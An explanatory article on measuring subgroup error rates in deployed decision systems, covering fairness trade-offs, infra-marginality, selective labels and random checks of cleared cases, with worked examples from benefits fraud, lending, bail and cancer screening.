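# Subgroup error rates, continuous monitoring and random checks of cleared cases in deployed decision systems

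## How decision systems err, and which errors come to light

A decision system is a procedure, now usually run by software, for sorting people or cases into those an organisation acts on and those it lets through. Benefit offices, tax authorities, banks, courts and hospitals use such systems on very large numbers of cases. Every system picks out some cases it should have left alone and lets through some it should have caught. A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error across the whole population, so it can be very high even when one part of the population bears a large share of the mistakes. Statisticians therefore calculate error rates by subgroup, meaning a part of the population defined by one or more characteristics, such as women over 60. This requires the true answer for each case, but many organisations look for it only in the cases they acted on. They can estimate the errors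 among the rest by checking a random sample of them.

### Score, threshold, action

In most decision systems, a statistical model uses what the organisation knows about a case to produce a score, typically an estimate of the probability that the case has some feature, such as fraud. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and an action follows. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) writes the risk score as *R(x)*, where *x* stands for the case's recorded characteristics, and the system selects the case when *R(x)* exceeds a threshold *t*. The threshold may come from a budget or from weighing the consequences of wrongly selecting a case against those of missing one. Where staff can handle only a fixed number of cases, they take the highest scores until capacity runs out, and the score of the last case they take becomes the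 threshold.

A decision system flags some cases for investigation, refusal or other action and clears others, letting them through without further examination. In fraud screening, a benefits office flags suspicious claims for an investigator. In lending, a bank flags applicants who seem likely to default and refuses them. In medical triage, hospital software flags patients who may be developing a dangerous condition and alerts a clinician.

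Usually a person reviews a flagged case before any action is taken. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the British benefits ministry, uses a model to screen requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of the benefit Universal Credit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, the model estimates in real time the probability that a request is fraudulent, and high-risk requests go to an employee who approves or declines them. The department describes this human decision as the ultimate safeguard. It protects honest claimants whom the model flags. If the employee approves their requests, they wait a median of one day longer for their money. But the record also mentions requests that are approved automatically, and the safeguard can't stop fraudulent ones among these because no employee reviews them.

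### The four results and the rates built on them

Here, a case is faulty if it actually has the feature the system is meant to detect, and sound if it does not. Each decision has one of four results. A true positive is a faulty case that the system flags, and a false positive is a sound case that it flags. A false negative is a faulty case that the system clears, and a true negative is a sound case that it clears. "Positive" means only that the system flagged the case, not that the result is good for the person concerned.

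Five rates summarise these results for a group:

- Base rate: the share of the group's cases that are truly faulty.
- False positive rate: of the sound cases in the group, the share that the system wrongly flags.
- False negative rate: of the faulty cases in the group, the share that the system wrongly clears.
- Precision: of the flagged cases in the group, the share that are truly faulty.
- False omission rate: of the cleared cases in the group, the share that are truly faulty.

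The false negative rate and the false omission rate are easy to confuse because both count missed cases, but the first divides them by all true cases and the second by all cases the system cleared. If a system misses half of all fraud, but fraud is rare, the false negative rate is 50% and the false omission rate may still be below 1%. Terminology also varies. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), a software toolkit for auditing such systems, uses "prevalence" for the base rate and reports a "false discovery rate", which is one minus precision. Engineers often report "recall", which is one minus the false negative rate.

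Consider an invented benefits office that receives 100,000 claims a year, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. In each group 5% of claims are faulty. The office's system produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B | All claims |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claims | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Faulty and flagged (true positives) | 3,600 | 250 | 3,850 |
| Sound and flagged (false positives) | 855 | 950 | 1,805 |
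| Faulty and cleared (false negatives) | 900 | 250 | 1,150 |
| Sound and cleared (true negatives) | 84,645 | 8,550 | 93,195 |
| Base rate (faulty ÷ all) | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| False positive rate (sound and flagged ÷ all sound) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 1.9% |
| False negative rate (faulty and cleared ÷ all faulty) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| Precision (faulty and flagged ÷ all flagged) | 80.8% | 20.8% | 68.1% |
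| False omission rate (faulty and cleared ÷ all cleared) | 1.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy (correct decisions ÷ all) | 98.1% | 88.0% | 97.0% |

The overall accuracy of 97.0% is close to group A's because nine in ten claims come from A. People with sound claims are ten times as likely to be investigated in group B as in group A. The system also detects faulty claims less well in group B, where it clears half of them. Since the base rates are equal, a higher rate of faulty claims in group B cannot explain the gap.

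Which of these rates matters most depends on how being flagged affects people. Saleiro and colleagues distinguish punitive actions, such as a housing inspection that may end in a fine, from assistive ones, such as help for people at risk of homelessness. When an action can hurt people, they advise focusing on false positives, and so on the false positive rate or precision. The false negative and false omission rates matter more when the action mostly helps, because a false negative then leaves someone in need without help.

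All of these calculations require a true answer for each case. Live systems normally use an investigator's finding instead, and investigators make mistakes. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), for example, counts a flag as correct when an employee then denies the payment, so a wrongful denial would count as a success of the model.

### Which errors leave a record

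The invented office would not have the complete view given in the table above. Suppose it investigates all 5,655 flagged claims and none of the others. It learns that 3,850 of them were faulty, and it can work out the precision for each group. It can also see that the system flags 12% of claims from group B and about 5% of those from group A. The higher flag rate for group B, combined with its much lower precision, already suggests a problem. DWP bases its fairness assessment on this type of comparison. It compares each group's rate of high-risk predictions with the share of those predictions that employees confirmed, and treats a mismatch between the two as a reason to look further.

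Neither measure contains any information about missed fraud. Of the 94,345 claims the invented office cleared, 1,150 were faulty, but its files on them look the same as its files on sound claims. Without knowing how many faulty claims it cleared, the office cannot calculate the false negative rate, the false omission rate or the base rate. Strictly speaking, it cannot calculate the false positive rate either, because that requires knowing how many of the cleared claims were sound. Checking the flagged claims more carefully does not solve this, because the same flagged claims are compatible with very different numbers of missed cases.

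A lender has the opposite problem. The same table could describe a year of loan applications, with "faulty" meaning that the applicant would default and "flagged" meaning that the bank refuses the loan. The bank finds out about the 1,150 defaulters it approved because they stop paying. It never finds out that 1,805 of the people it refused would have repaid, more than half of them from group B. The bank can therefore calculate its false omission rate but not its precision.

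D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls meeting this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether a model would decide applications better than its loan officers had. Repayment records showed who was right when the model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there were no such records for loans that an officer had refused and the model would have approved. D'Amour adds that approving a bad loan costs the lender money, while the error that leaves no record, refusing a good one, mostly hurts the applicant.

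When an organisation learns the true answer only for cases that received one of the possible decisions, researchers call the problem selective labels. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses bail alongside child welfare, where agencies observe some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for the reports they investigate. The court therefore lacks outcomes for the people it flagged and detained, while the child welfare agency lacks some outcomes for the reports it cleared. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the same problem in laboratory testing, hiring, policing, financial auditing and content moderation, among other fields.

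Medical researchers call this verification bias. In screening for prostate cancer, doctors recommend a biopsy only for men whose blood level of a protein exceeds a cut-off such as 4 nanograms per millilitre. As *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* points out, this leaves little information on whether men below the cut-off have cancer.

A system's purpose is a poor guide to which of its errors stay hidden. Card-payment screening looks for fraud, as the benefits office does, but its hidden errors resemble the lender's. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk on fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat explains that when the system lets a fraudulent payment through, the real cardholder eventually notices and disputes it, sometimes two months later. When the system blocks a payment, nobody can observe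 whether a dispute would have followed. The difference from the benefits office seems to be that missed card fraud has a victim with a reason to complain, while someone who receives money on a faulty claim has good reason to keep quiet.

In some systems, both kinds of error are easier to discover. A patient whose sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) triggers no alert is still in hospital, where a later diagnosis can reveal the miss. Such diagnoses allowed outside researchers to establish, in a study that Liu and colleagues cite, that a widely used sepsis model had failed to identify 67% of the patients with sepsis.

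Failing to see errors does more harm when the organisation then uses its own records as evidence. In a feedback loop, a system's decisions shape the data that people later use to judge or retrain it. The loop is self-sealing when the system's errors produce no record that people could use to correct them.

### Counter-sampling and its other names

When a decision system gets no feedback on the cases it clears, the direct remedy is counter-sampling, which means examining a random sample of those cases to find what the system missed. The sample must be random because staff who choose cases by suspicion will tend to pick the kinds the system already flags. If each case's chance of selection is known, the findings can be scaled up to an estimate for all cleared cases.

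Random checks of cleared cases have no common name, and the terms in use cover slightly different practices. DWP, which uses the term "control group", mixes a random sample of requests with the high-risk ones. The employee who decides a request is not told its risk rating or whether the model referred it, which keeps the flag from influencing the decision.

According to the *Enquiry Manual*, the internal guidance of the UK tax authority HMRC, analysts pick a very small proportion of self-assessment returns entirely at random for a full enquiry. Inspectors must never reject such a case because it looks low-risk, and must work it exactly as they would any other. The draw covers all returns, including some that HMRC would have chosen anyway, so it is broader than counter-sampling, but the selected returns that the risk assessment had passed over serve the same purpose.

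In large lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and software helps find them among huge collections. Lawyers call one check on this software an elusion test. ACEDS, an association of specialists in this work, defines the test as a random sample of all documents that are not due for handover or human review. According to the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed official in a US patent case also included documents that people had read and judged irrelevant, so that version tests the human reviewers as well as the software.

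American school authorities verify a sample of the applications they have approved for free or reduced-price meals. Under the standard method in *Selecting Your Sample Size*, the New York State Education Department's guidance for 2025–26, they check 3% of approved applications or 3,000, whichever is fewer, starting with households whose reported income is within $100 a month of the limit. A family that greatly understated its income would normally escape this check. The Oregon Department of Education describes an alternative method that selects the 3% at random from all approved applications, and only this method is counter-sampling in the full sense.

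Banks face a similar choice when they monitor transactions for money laundering. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024) mentions below-the-line testing, in which a bank tries lower alert thresholds to see what the current ones miss. This testing usually concentrates on cases just below the current thresholds. The report also describes a bank whose model re-scores every alert and automatically dismisses the low-risk ones. Staff then check a sample of the dismissals, and the bank tracks the percentage that the model dismissed wrongly. These sample checks cover only transactions that had raised an alert.

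None of this helps a lender or a payments company learn about the people it turned away. To do that, it has to let some of the cases it would have refused go through and wait for the outcome. In the simplest version Manapat describes, the payment system gives every transaction it would have blocked a 5% chance of going ahead. A benefits office that checks a cleared claim spends an investigator's time, but a payments company that releases a suspicious transaction pays for any fraud that follows. Manapat imagines the company's risk team budgeting $10,000 a month for this.

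## Theory: why an average hides errors concentrated in one group

### Accuracy is weighted by group size

A decision system's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of the cases. For the invented benefits office, this is 0.9 × 98.05% + 0.1 × 88.0% ≈ 97.0%. If accuracy in group B fell by another ten percentage points, overall accuracy would fall by only one. Even if the system got half of group B's claims wrong, it would still decide about 93% of all claims correctly.

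Group B makes a tenth of the claims but accounts for 950 of the 1,805 people the system wrongly flags, or 53%. Overall accuracy would be the same if those 1,805 mistakes were spread over the two groups in proportion to their size.

Accuracy also makes a system look better than it is when the feature it is meant to detect is rare. Only 5% of the claims are faulty, so an office that flagged none would be right 95% of the time. The system is slightly more accurate than that across all claims, but in group B its accuracy is 88.0%, which is lower than if the office had flagged none.

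### The kind of error and its cost

Flagging a sound claim for investigation and paying a faulty one each count as one error when calculating accuracy. In group B, the system makes 1,200 errors by flagging 950 sound claims and paying 250 faulty ones. A useless system that flagged 700 sound claims from group B and missed all 500 faulty ones would also make 1,200 errors and have the same accuracy of 88.0%.

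*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that choosing the most accurate system minimizes the harm from errors only if false positives and false negatives are equally harmful. In criminal sentencing, that would mean wrongful imprisonment is as harmful as wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, it would mean a missed cancer, which may kill, is as harmful as an unnecessary treatment, which can cause erectile dysfunction.

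One alternative is net benefit, a measure from medical statistics. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes it as giving every true positive the same credit and every false positive a penalty that depends on the relative harm of the two errors. Suppose a wrongful investigation does *w* times as much harm as catching a faulty claim does good. Flagging is then worth 3,600 − 855*w* in group A and 250 − 950*w* in group B. The total stays positive in group A until *w* reaches about 4.2, but in group B it turns negative once *w* passes about 0.26. An office that set *w* at one half should keep using the system in group A and stop using it, at least in its present form, in group B.

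### Combinations of characteristics

Breaking the figures down by group helps only if the breakdown includes the group where the errors are concentrated. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A system flags every black man and every white woman, and no one else. It therefore flags half of each race and half of each sex, so a report by race and a report by sex would both show no difference. If faulty cases are equally common in all four combinations, the false positive rate is also 50% for each race and each sex, although it is 100% for black men and zero for black women.

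Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten characteristics with two values each produce 1,024 full combinations, many of them with few members. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a badly treated combination is computationally hard in the worst case, so a fast method that always succeeds is unlikely to exist. Ordinary machine-learning techniques can still do well in practice. On the "Communities and Crime" data set, the researchers used them to bring false positive rates close together across all groups that a weighted sum of 18 characteristics could define.

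However, an auditor can't insist on equal error rates for every conceivable group, because any imperfect system has a 100% error rate for the group consisting of the people it got wrong. The auditor has to decide which characteristics and combinations matter before looking at the errors.

### An identity that links the rates

Once an organisation has figures for each group, it may want all of them to be equal. A short calculation shows why this is often impossible. Take a group of *N* cases with base rate *p*. It contains *pN* faulty cases, and the system catches a share of them equal to one minus the false negative rate. This gives the number of true positives:

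*pN* × (1 − false negative rate)

By the definition of precision, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision false positives for each true positive. Multiplying the number of true positives by this ratio gives the number of false positives. The group has (1 − *p*)*N* sound cases. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate, and *N* cancels out:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

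For group B, the first factor is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.0526. The second is 950 ÷ 250, or 3.8, and the third is 0.5. Their product is 0.10, which matches the 10% in the office's table. Group A has the same first factor because its base rate is the same, but its second factor is only 0.2375 and its third is 0.8. Group B's lower precision alone would make its false positive rate sixteen times group A's. The gap is only tenfold because the system catches half of group B's faulty claims, compared with 80% of group A's.

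Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless the system makes no mistakes.

Suppose that 10% of claims in group B were faulty instead of 5%, and that a better system achieved 80% precision and a 20% false negative rate in both groups. The false positive rate would be 1.1% in group A and 2.2% in group B. To remove this gap while keeping precision at 80% in both groups, the office would have to miss 62% of the faulty claims in group B. If it instead kept the false negative rates equal, precision would have to rise to 89% in group B while staying at 80% in group A, so a flagged claim would be more likely to be faulty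 in group B.

Chouldechova prefers, at least in some cases, to give up equal precision, which an organisation can do by setting different thresholds for different groups. The alternatives help one set of people at the expense of another. In her setting, where a high score brings a harsher penalty, treating people who do not reoffend equally across groups may widen the gap between groups among people who do.

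### The same conflict in scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores, before any threshold turns them into decisions. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% truly have the feature.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the feature have the same average score in each group.
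- Balance for the positive class: people with the feature have the same average score in each group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or if prediction is perfect. Let *x* be the average score of people in a group without the feature, and *y* the average score of those with it. Under calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, so *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, which rearranges to *p*(1 − *y*) = (1 − *p*)*x*. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too, unless *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which is perfect prediction.

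The theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a panel of human judges. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if the three conditions nearly hold, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

Later work examines how much this matters in practice. According to *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), the three conditions share a total "unfairness budget", whose size depends on how the model's prediction errors relate to differences between the groups. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real data sets in which researchers who allowed small gaps found many models that nearly satisfied several criteria at once. This is consistent with the theorems, because a small difference in base rates forces only small gaps.

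The system may also change the base rate. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who choose whether to comply based on the rule they face, and shows that some rules can then achieve both equal precision and equal error rates across groups. Whether benefit claimants or borrowers respond as the model requires is an empirical question.

### One threshold, different error rates

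If some gaps are unavoidable, not every gap is a sign of unfair treatment. Suppose the office knows the exact probability that each claim is faulty and investigates every claim above 50%. Two towns, X and Y, send in 1,000 claims each. Every claim has either a 10% or a 60% chance of being faulty, and the towns differ only in how many of each kind they send.

| | Town X | Town Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims with a 10% risk | 800 | 500 |
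| Claims with a 60% risk | 200 | 500 |
| Base rate | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Precision | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 30.8% |
| False negative rate | 40.0% | 14.3% |

The office treats any two claims with the same risk identically, and its flags are equally reliable in both towns. But people with sound claims are three times as likely to be investigated in Y as in the other town. *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) makes the same point with people sorted into two rooms. If scores are generally higher in one room, applying the same standard to both produces different error rates, even though nobody considered the room when deciding.

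Economists and statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. To find out whether an office holds everyone to one standard, an observer has to look at the margin, the cases whose risk is close to the threshold. Error rates average over all cases, including those far from the threshold, so they change with the mix of cases even when the standard stays the same. If town Y sent in another 1,000 claims with almost no risk, its false positive rate would drop sharply, even though the office would still investigate the same people. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that differences in error rates are better evidence of the groups' risk distributions than of the quality of the decisions.

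Groups A and B have equal base rates, but their risk distributions can still differ. The office's results would fit a single threshold of 15%. Flagged claims would then have an average risk of 80.8% in group A and 20.8% in group B, both above the threshold, and cleared claims would average 1.1% and 2.8%. In that case, the office's information would separate faulty claims from sound ones well in group A and poorly in group B. But the same results would also fit a much lower threshold for group B, so the rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

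Averages can even suggest discrimination against the wrong group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) gives a hypothetical example in which police search drivers from a red group and a blue group. The police appear to discriminate against red drivers, based on how often they search each group and how often they find something. But the same figures could arise if police searched blue drivers at a 25% chance of finding something and red drivers only at 30%, which would discriminate against blue drivers. DWP's fairness assessment relies on the same kind of comparison, so it could be misread in the same way.

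### What forced equality can cost

Forcing error rates to match across groups can make decisions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with court data from Broward County, Florida, supposing that the right policy is to detain defendants whose risk of violent reoffending exceeds 25%. The least harmful way to equalise false positive rates between black and white defendants sets the threshold at 17% for one race and 31% for the other. Courts would then detain some people whose risk is too low to justify it, and release others whose risk is too high. Where most violence takes place within a community, the neighbours of the people released would suffer much of the harm.

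Less accurate predictions can also close the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants. Two researchers blurred the risk estimates for black defendants by merging low-risk and high-risk people and assigning them all their average risk. This lowered black defendants' false positive rate until it matched that of white defendants, but by then the estimates were barely better than chance. Luck, rather than risk, would largely determine which black defendants the court detained.

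Equal reliability does not guarantee fair treatment either. A bank that wants to turn away black applicants could score everyone by postcode alone and ignore income and credit history. If black and white residents of the same area default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank could still use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas, much as American banks once did in the illegal practice of redlining.

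### Tracing a gap to its cause

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue more generally that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness. They assume that accurate prediction for each group is the right goal, and work out when a model that makes the best predictions possible from the available information would perform equally well in every group. The answer depends on how the groups differ, and they start from four simple cases. The medical examples here are illustrations.

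| Case | How the groups differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Recorded characteristics differ, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk | One group is older, and age raises the risk equally in both |
| Outcome shift | Recorded characteristics are alike, but something unrecorded changes the risk | One group lives with pollution that nobody measures |
| Label shift | The base rate differs, but people with the condition look alike in every group, as do people without it | A disease is commoner in one group but has the same symptoms |
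| Presentation shift | The base rate is the same, but the signs differ | A disease is equally common but has different symptoms |

The best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these cases. Equal false positive and false negative rates follow only under label shift, and only if the model ignores group membership. It is easier to ensure that a given score means the same thing in every group. This holds in all four cases if the model makes the best use of group membership, and under covariate shift even if the model ignores it.

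Removing sex or race from a model can make it less fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that in the Broward County data, women reoffended about as often as men whose scores were two points lower on a ten-point scale, so a score that left out sex overstated the women's risk.

To find the source of a gap, Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a weighted comparison to the usual breakdown by group. The analyst picks a variable that might explain the gap and weights the cases in the whole population until their mix matches the group's. If performance on the weighted population matches performance on the group, the difference in mix explains the gap. In town Y, 50% of claims carry a 60% risk, compared with 35% of claims in the two towns together. Weighting the combined claims so that half carry a 60% risk raises their false positive rate from 19.3% to 30.8%, the same as in Y.

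The right variable depends on the causal case, so the analyst needs to state what they assume about how the data arose:

- Under covariate shift, match on recorded characteristics.
- Under label shift, match on the true outcome, provided the model ignores group membership.
- If the model makes the best use of group membership, match on its score.

A test of the method on US census data used one model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and another to predict whether a person has public health insurance. Differences in recorded characteristics explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups for income. They explained less of it for insurance, where adding a person's group as an input improved predictions for nearly every group. The income scores were also unreliable for people whose race was recorded as "Other". Adding race to the shared model did not fix this, but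 fitting a separate model for each group did.

Under covariate shift, any model that ignores group membership, however poorly it predicts, will pass the weighted comparison when the analyst matches on recorded characteristics. The test therefore cannot show whether better modelling would remove a gap.

Selection is a more serious obstacle. It occurs when a case's chance of entering the data depends on its characteristics, its group or its true outcome, as when an office knows the truth only about claims it flagged. If that chance depends on the outcome together with either characteristics or group, a model that is accurate on the data can be inaccurate for the population. The breakdown by group and the weighted comparison are then valid only under explicit assumptions about how cases entered the data.

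### The people who bear the errors

A higher false positive rate harms people in the affected group, whatever its cause. Chouldechova considers a policy under which everyone flagged as high-risk receives a long sentence and everyone else a short one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average sentence between two groups equals the difference between the long and short sentences multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. The same formula works for delays. If an investigation holds up a payment for 30 days, people with sound claims wait an average of 3 days in group B and 0.3 days in group A. These waits are the same whether the gap results from a lower threshold or from poor information. In the second case, the disadvantaged group is "paying the price for the uncertainty", a phrase of the computer scientist Nathan Srebro quoted in *What Should We Do when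 Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*

The legal philosopher Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that error rates matter because fairness mostly concerns what a decision-maker does. Precision helps a decision-maker judge what to believe about a flagged person, but the right action also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is far worse than a wrongful award of damages. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a sign of how the two errors are weighted in a system. In the invented office this ratio is 1 to 20 for group A and 1 to 5 for group B.

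She accepts the infra-marginality argument, so she does not treat an unequal ratio as proof of unfairness. She sees it as a reason to spend more on checking the data, especially for groups that have suffered discrimination, and to ask whether the system compounds an earlier injustice. For example, if people who were abused as children reoffend more often, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict accurately and still add to the harm the abuse did.

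Others give error rates less weight. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* summarises the philosopher Brian Hedden's argument that even the best possible predictions, uninfluenced by group membership, can produce unequal error rates between groups with equal base rates. Hedden concludes that such gaps have no bearing on fairness. This seems hasty, since a gap that can arise innocently may still matter. An office that finds a tenfold gap doesn't yet know whether the cause is innocent, so it has reason to investigate.

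Some researchers hope that requiring equal error rates would push organisations to collect better information about the groups they serve badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the existing information on those groups may be no worse than on others. In the Florida data, risk estimates ranked black defendants slightly more accurately than white ones, despite a much higher false positive rate for the former. Better data would probably help group B if the single-threshold reading is right, but it would do little for town Y if nothing more can be learned about its claims.

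### Choosing a measure

The choice of rate depends on who is asking and what they need to decide. In the invented office, the main users would need these figures:

| Who is asking | What they want to know | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| An investigator with a flagged claim | How likely is this claim to be faulty? | Precision | 80.8% | 20.8% |
| A person with a sound claim | How likely am I to face an investigation? | False positive rate | 1.0% | 10.0% |
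| A manager responsible for losses | What share of faulty claims do we miss? | False negative rate | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| An auditor of cleared claims | How many of these are faulty? | False omission rate | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| A court or regulator | Does the office apply one standard to everyone? | Risk at which each group's claims are flagged | Unknown | Unknown |

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that in hiring, employers care more about precision and applicants more about error rates. If qualified women know that an employer's system often rejects people like them, some will not apply, and others will not invest in the skills the job requires. Unequal error rates can therefore change who applies and how qualified they are, and so change the base rates the employer later observes.

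## Theory: what flagged cases alone cannot reveal

The group comparisons so far have used the true answer for every claim. An office that investigates only flagged claims does not know the true answers for cleared claims, and collecting more records of flagged claims will not provide them. To make these comparisons, the office has to make assumptions about the cleared claims or examine some of them.

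### One set of records, two possible truths

Researchers describe the selective labels problem with three quantities for each case. *X* is the case's recorded characteristics. *Y* is 1 if the case is truly faulty and 0 if it is sound. *Z* is 1 if the organisation learns *Y* and 0 if it does not. The records contain *X* and *Z* for every case, but *Y* only where *Z* is 1. In the benefits office, *Z* is 1 for flagged claims, and at the bank it is 1 for applicants who received a loan.

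A group's base rate is the sum of a visible part and a hidden part:

P(*Y* = 1) = P(*Z* = 1) × P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = 1) + P(*Z* = 0) × P(*Y* = 1 | *Z* = 0)

The vertical bar means "among cases where". The records give every term on the right except the last, which is the share of faulty cases among those nobody checked. In the benefits office, this share is the false omission rate.

In the office's full table, 250 of the 8,800 claims it cleared in group B were faulty. Suppose the number were 2,000 instead:

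| Group B | If 250 cleared claims are faulty | If 2,000 cleared claims are faulty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged and found faulty | 250 | 250 |
| Flagged and found sound | 950 | 950 |
| Cleared, never checked | 8,800 | 8,800 |
| Precision | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Base rate | 5.0% | 22.5% |
| False positive rate | 10.0% | 12.3% |
| False negative rate | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| False omission rate | 2.8% | 22.7% |

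The office's file holds the same claims, characteristics, 1,200 findings and 8,800 blanks in both columns. Any method that uses only this file, however advanced, therefore gives the same estimate of the false negative rate in both columns, and the estimate must be wrong in at least one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) states the general result that, if nothing restricts how outcomes come to light, any share of faulty cases from zero to 100% among the unobserved cases of each kind fits the data.

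Ruling out the second column requires an assumption about claims the office has not seen. In that column, cleared claims in group B would be faulty slightly more often than flagged ones, so the system would do worse there than random selection. The office may be confident that its system is better than that, but this assumption excludes very little. With 1,800 missed claims, the system would still do better than random selection, and its false negative rate would be 88%.

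### The limits that the records do set

Let *m* be the number of faulty claims among the 8,800 that the office cleared in group B. The false negative rate is *m* ÷ (250 + *m*), which ranges from zero if no cleared claim is faulty to about 97% if all of them are. The false positive rate could be anywhere from 9.7% to 100%, and the base rate anywhere from 2.5% to 90.5%. Economists call such limits worst-case bounds, and the econometrician Charles Manski developed them in work beginning in 1989. In group A the false negative rate could be anywhere from zero to 96%, so the office cannot tell in which group it misses the larger share of faulty claims.

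Collecting more flagged cases does not narrow this range. After ten years at the same rates, the office would have found 2,500 faulty claims in group B and cleared 88,000 claims unchecked, so the upper limit would still be 97% (88,000 ÷ 90,500). A larger sample reduces random error, but the width of this range depends on the share of claims that nobody checks.

Investigating claims just below the threshold helps a little. Suppose the office checked the next 1,000 highest-scoring claims in group B and found 100 of them faulty. The original threshold must then have missed at least 100 faulty claims, so the false negative rate is at least 29%. The upper limit on that rate would hardly move, because 7,800 claims would remain unchecked. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows how to calculate how much uncertainty a given set of extra outcomes would remove from estimates of losses in the worst cases, and how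 to rank possible sets by the uncertainty they remove per unit of cost.

The bank is missing fewer outcomes. If it refused 1,200 applicants from group B and 250 of the 8,800 it approved defaulted, its false positive rate must be between zero and 12.3%, a fairly narrow range. Its false negative rate could be anywhere from 17% to 100%, depending on how many refused applicants would have defaulted.

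### Biopsies, loans and bail

Medical statisticians worked on this problem, which they call verification bias, long before machine learning. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
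|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers. That gives a sensitivity (one minus the false negative rate) of 91%, which is misleading because doctors checked three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans but only a tenth of the others. The correction divides each count of confirmed cancers by the share of patients checked:

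corrected sensitivity = (50 ÷ 0.75) / [(50 ÷ 0.75) + (5 ÷ 0.10)] = 66.7 / 116.7 = 57%

The same method raises the estimated specificity (one minus the false positive rate) from 58% to 91%. The scan turns out to be poor at finding cancer and good at ruling it out, the reverse of how it first seemed. The method applies the proportions found in verified patients to unverified patients with the same result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the method to a prostate cancer study in which three screening tests together determined who was checked.

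The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, having a biopsy is unrelated to having cancer. Suppose the 40 patients who had biopsies despite normal scans had them because they had felt a lump, and nobody recorded this. They would be more likely to have cancer than the 360 patients with normal scans and no biopsy. If none of those 360 had cancer, the scan's true sensitivity would be about 93%, not 57%. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of breast cancer diagnosis, reduces this risk by also including the imaging and clinical information that influenced who was checked, but this works only for influences that were recorded.

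The result can also depend on one or two patients. If two of the 40 had confirmed cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and if only one did, it would be 87%. A real study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no missed cases among 435 participants. One missed case would have lowered that to 70%.

The benefits office cannot use the formula because it has checked none of its cleared claims, which makes the last term zero divided by zero.

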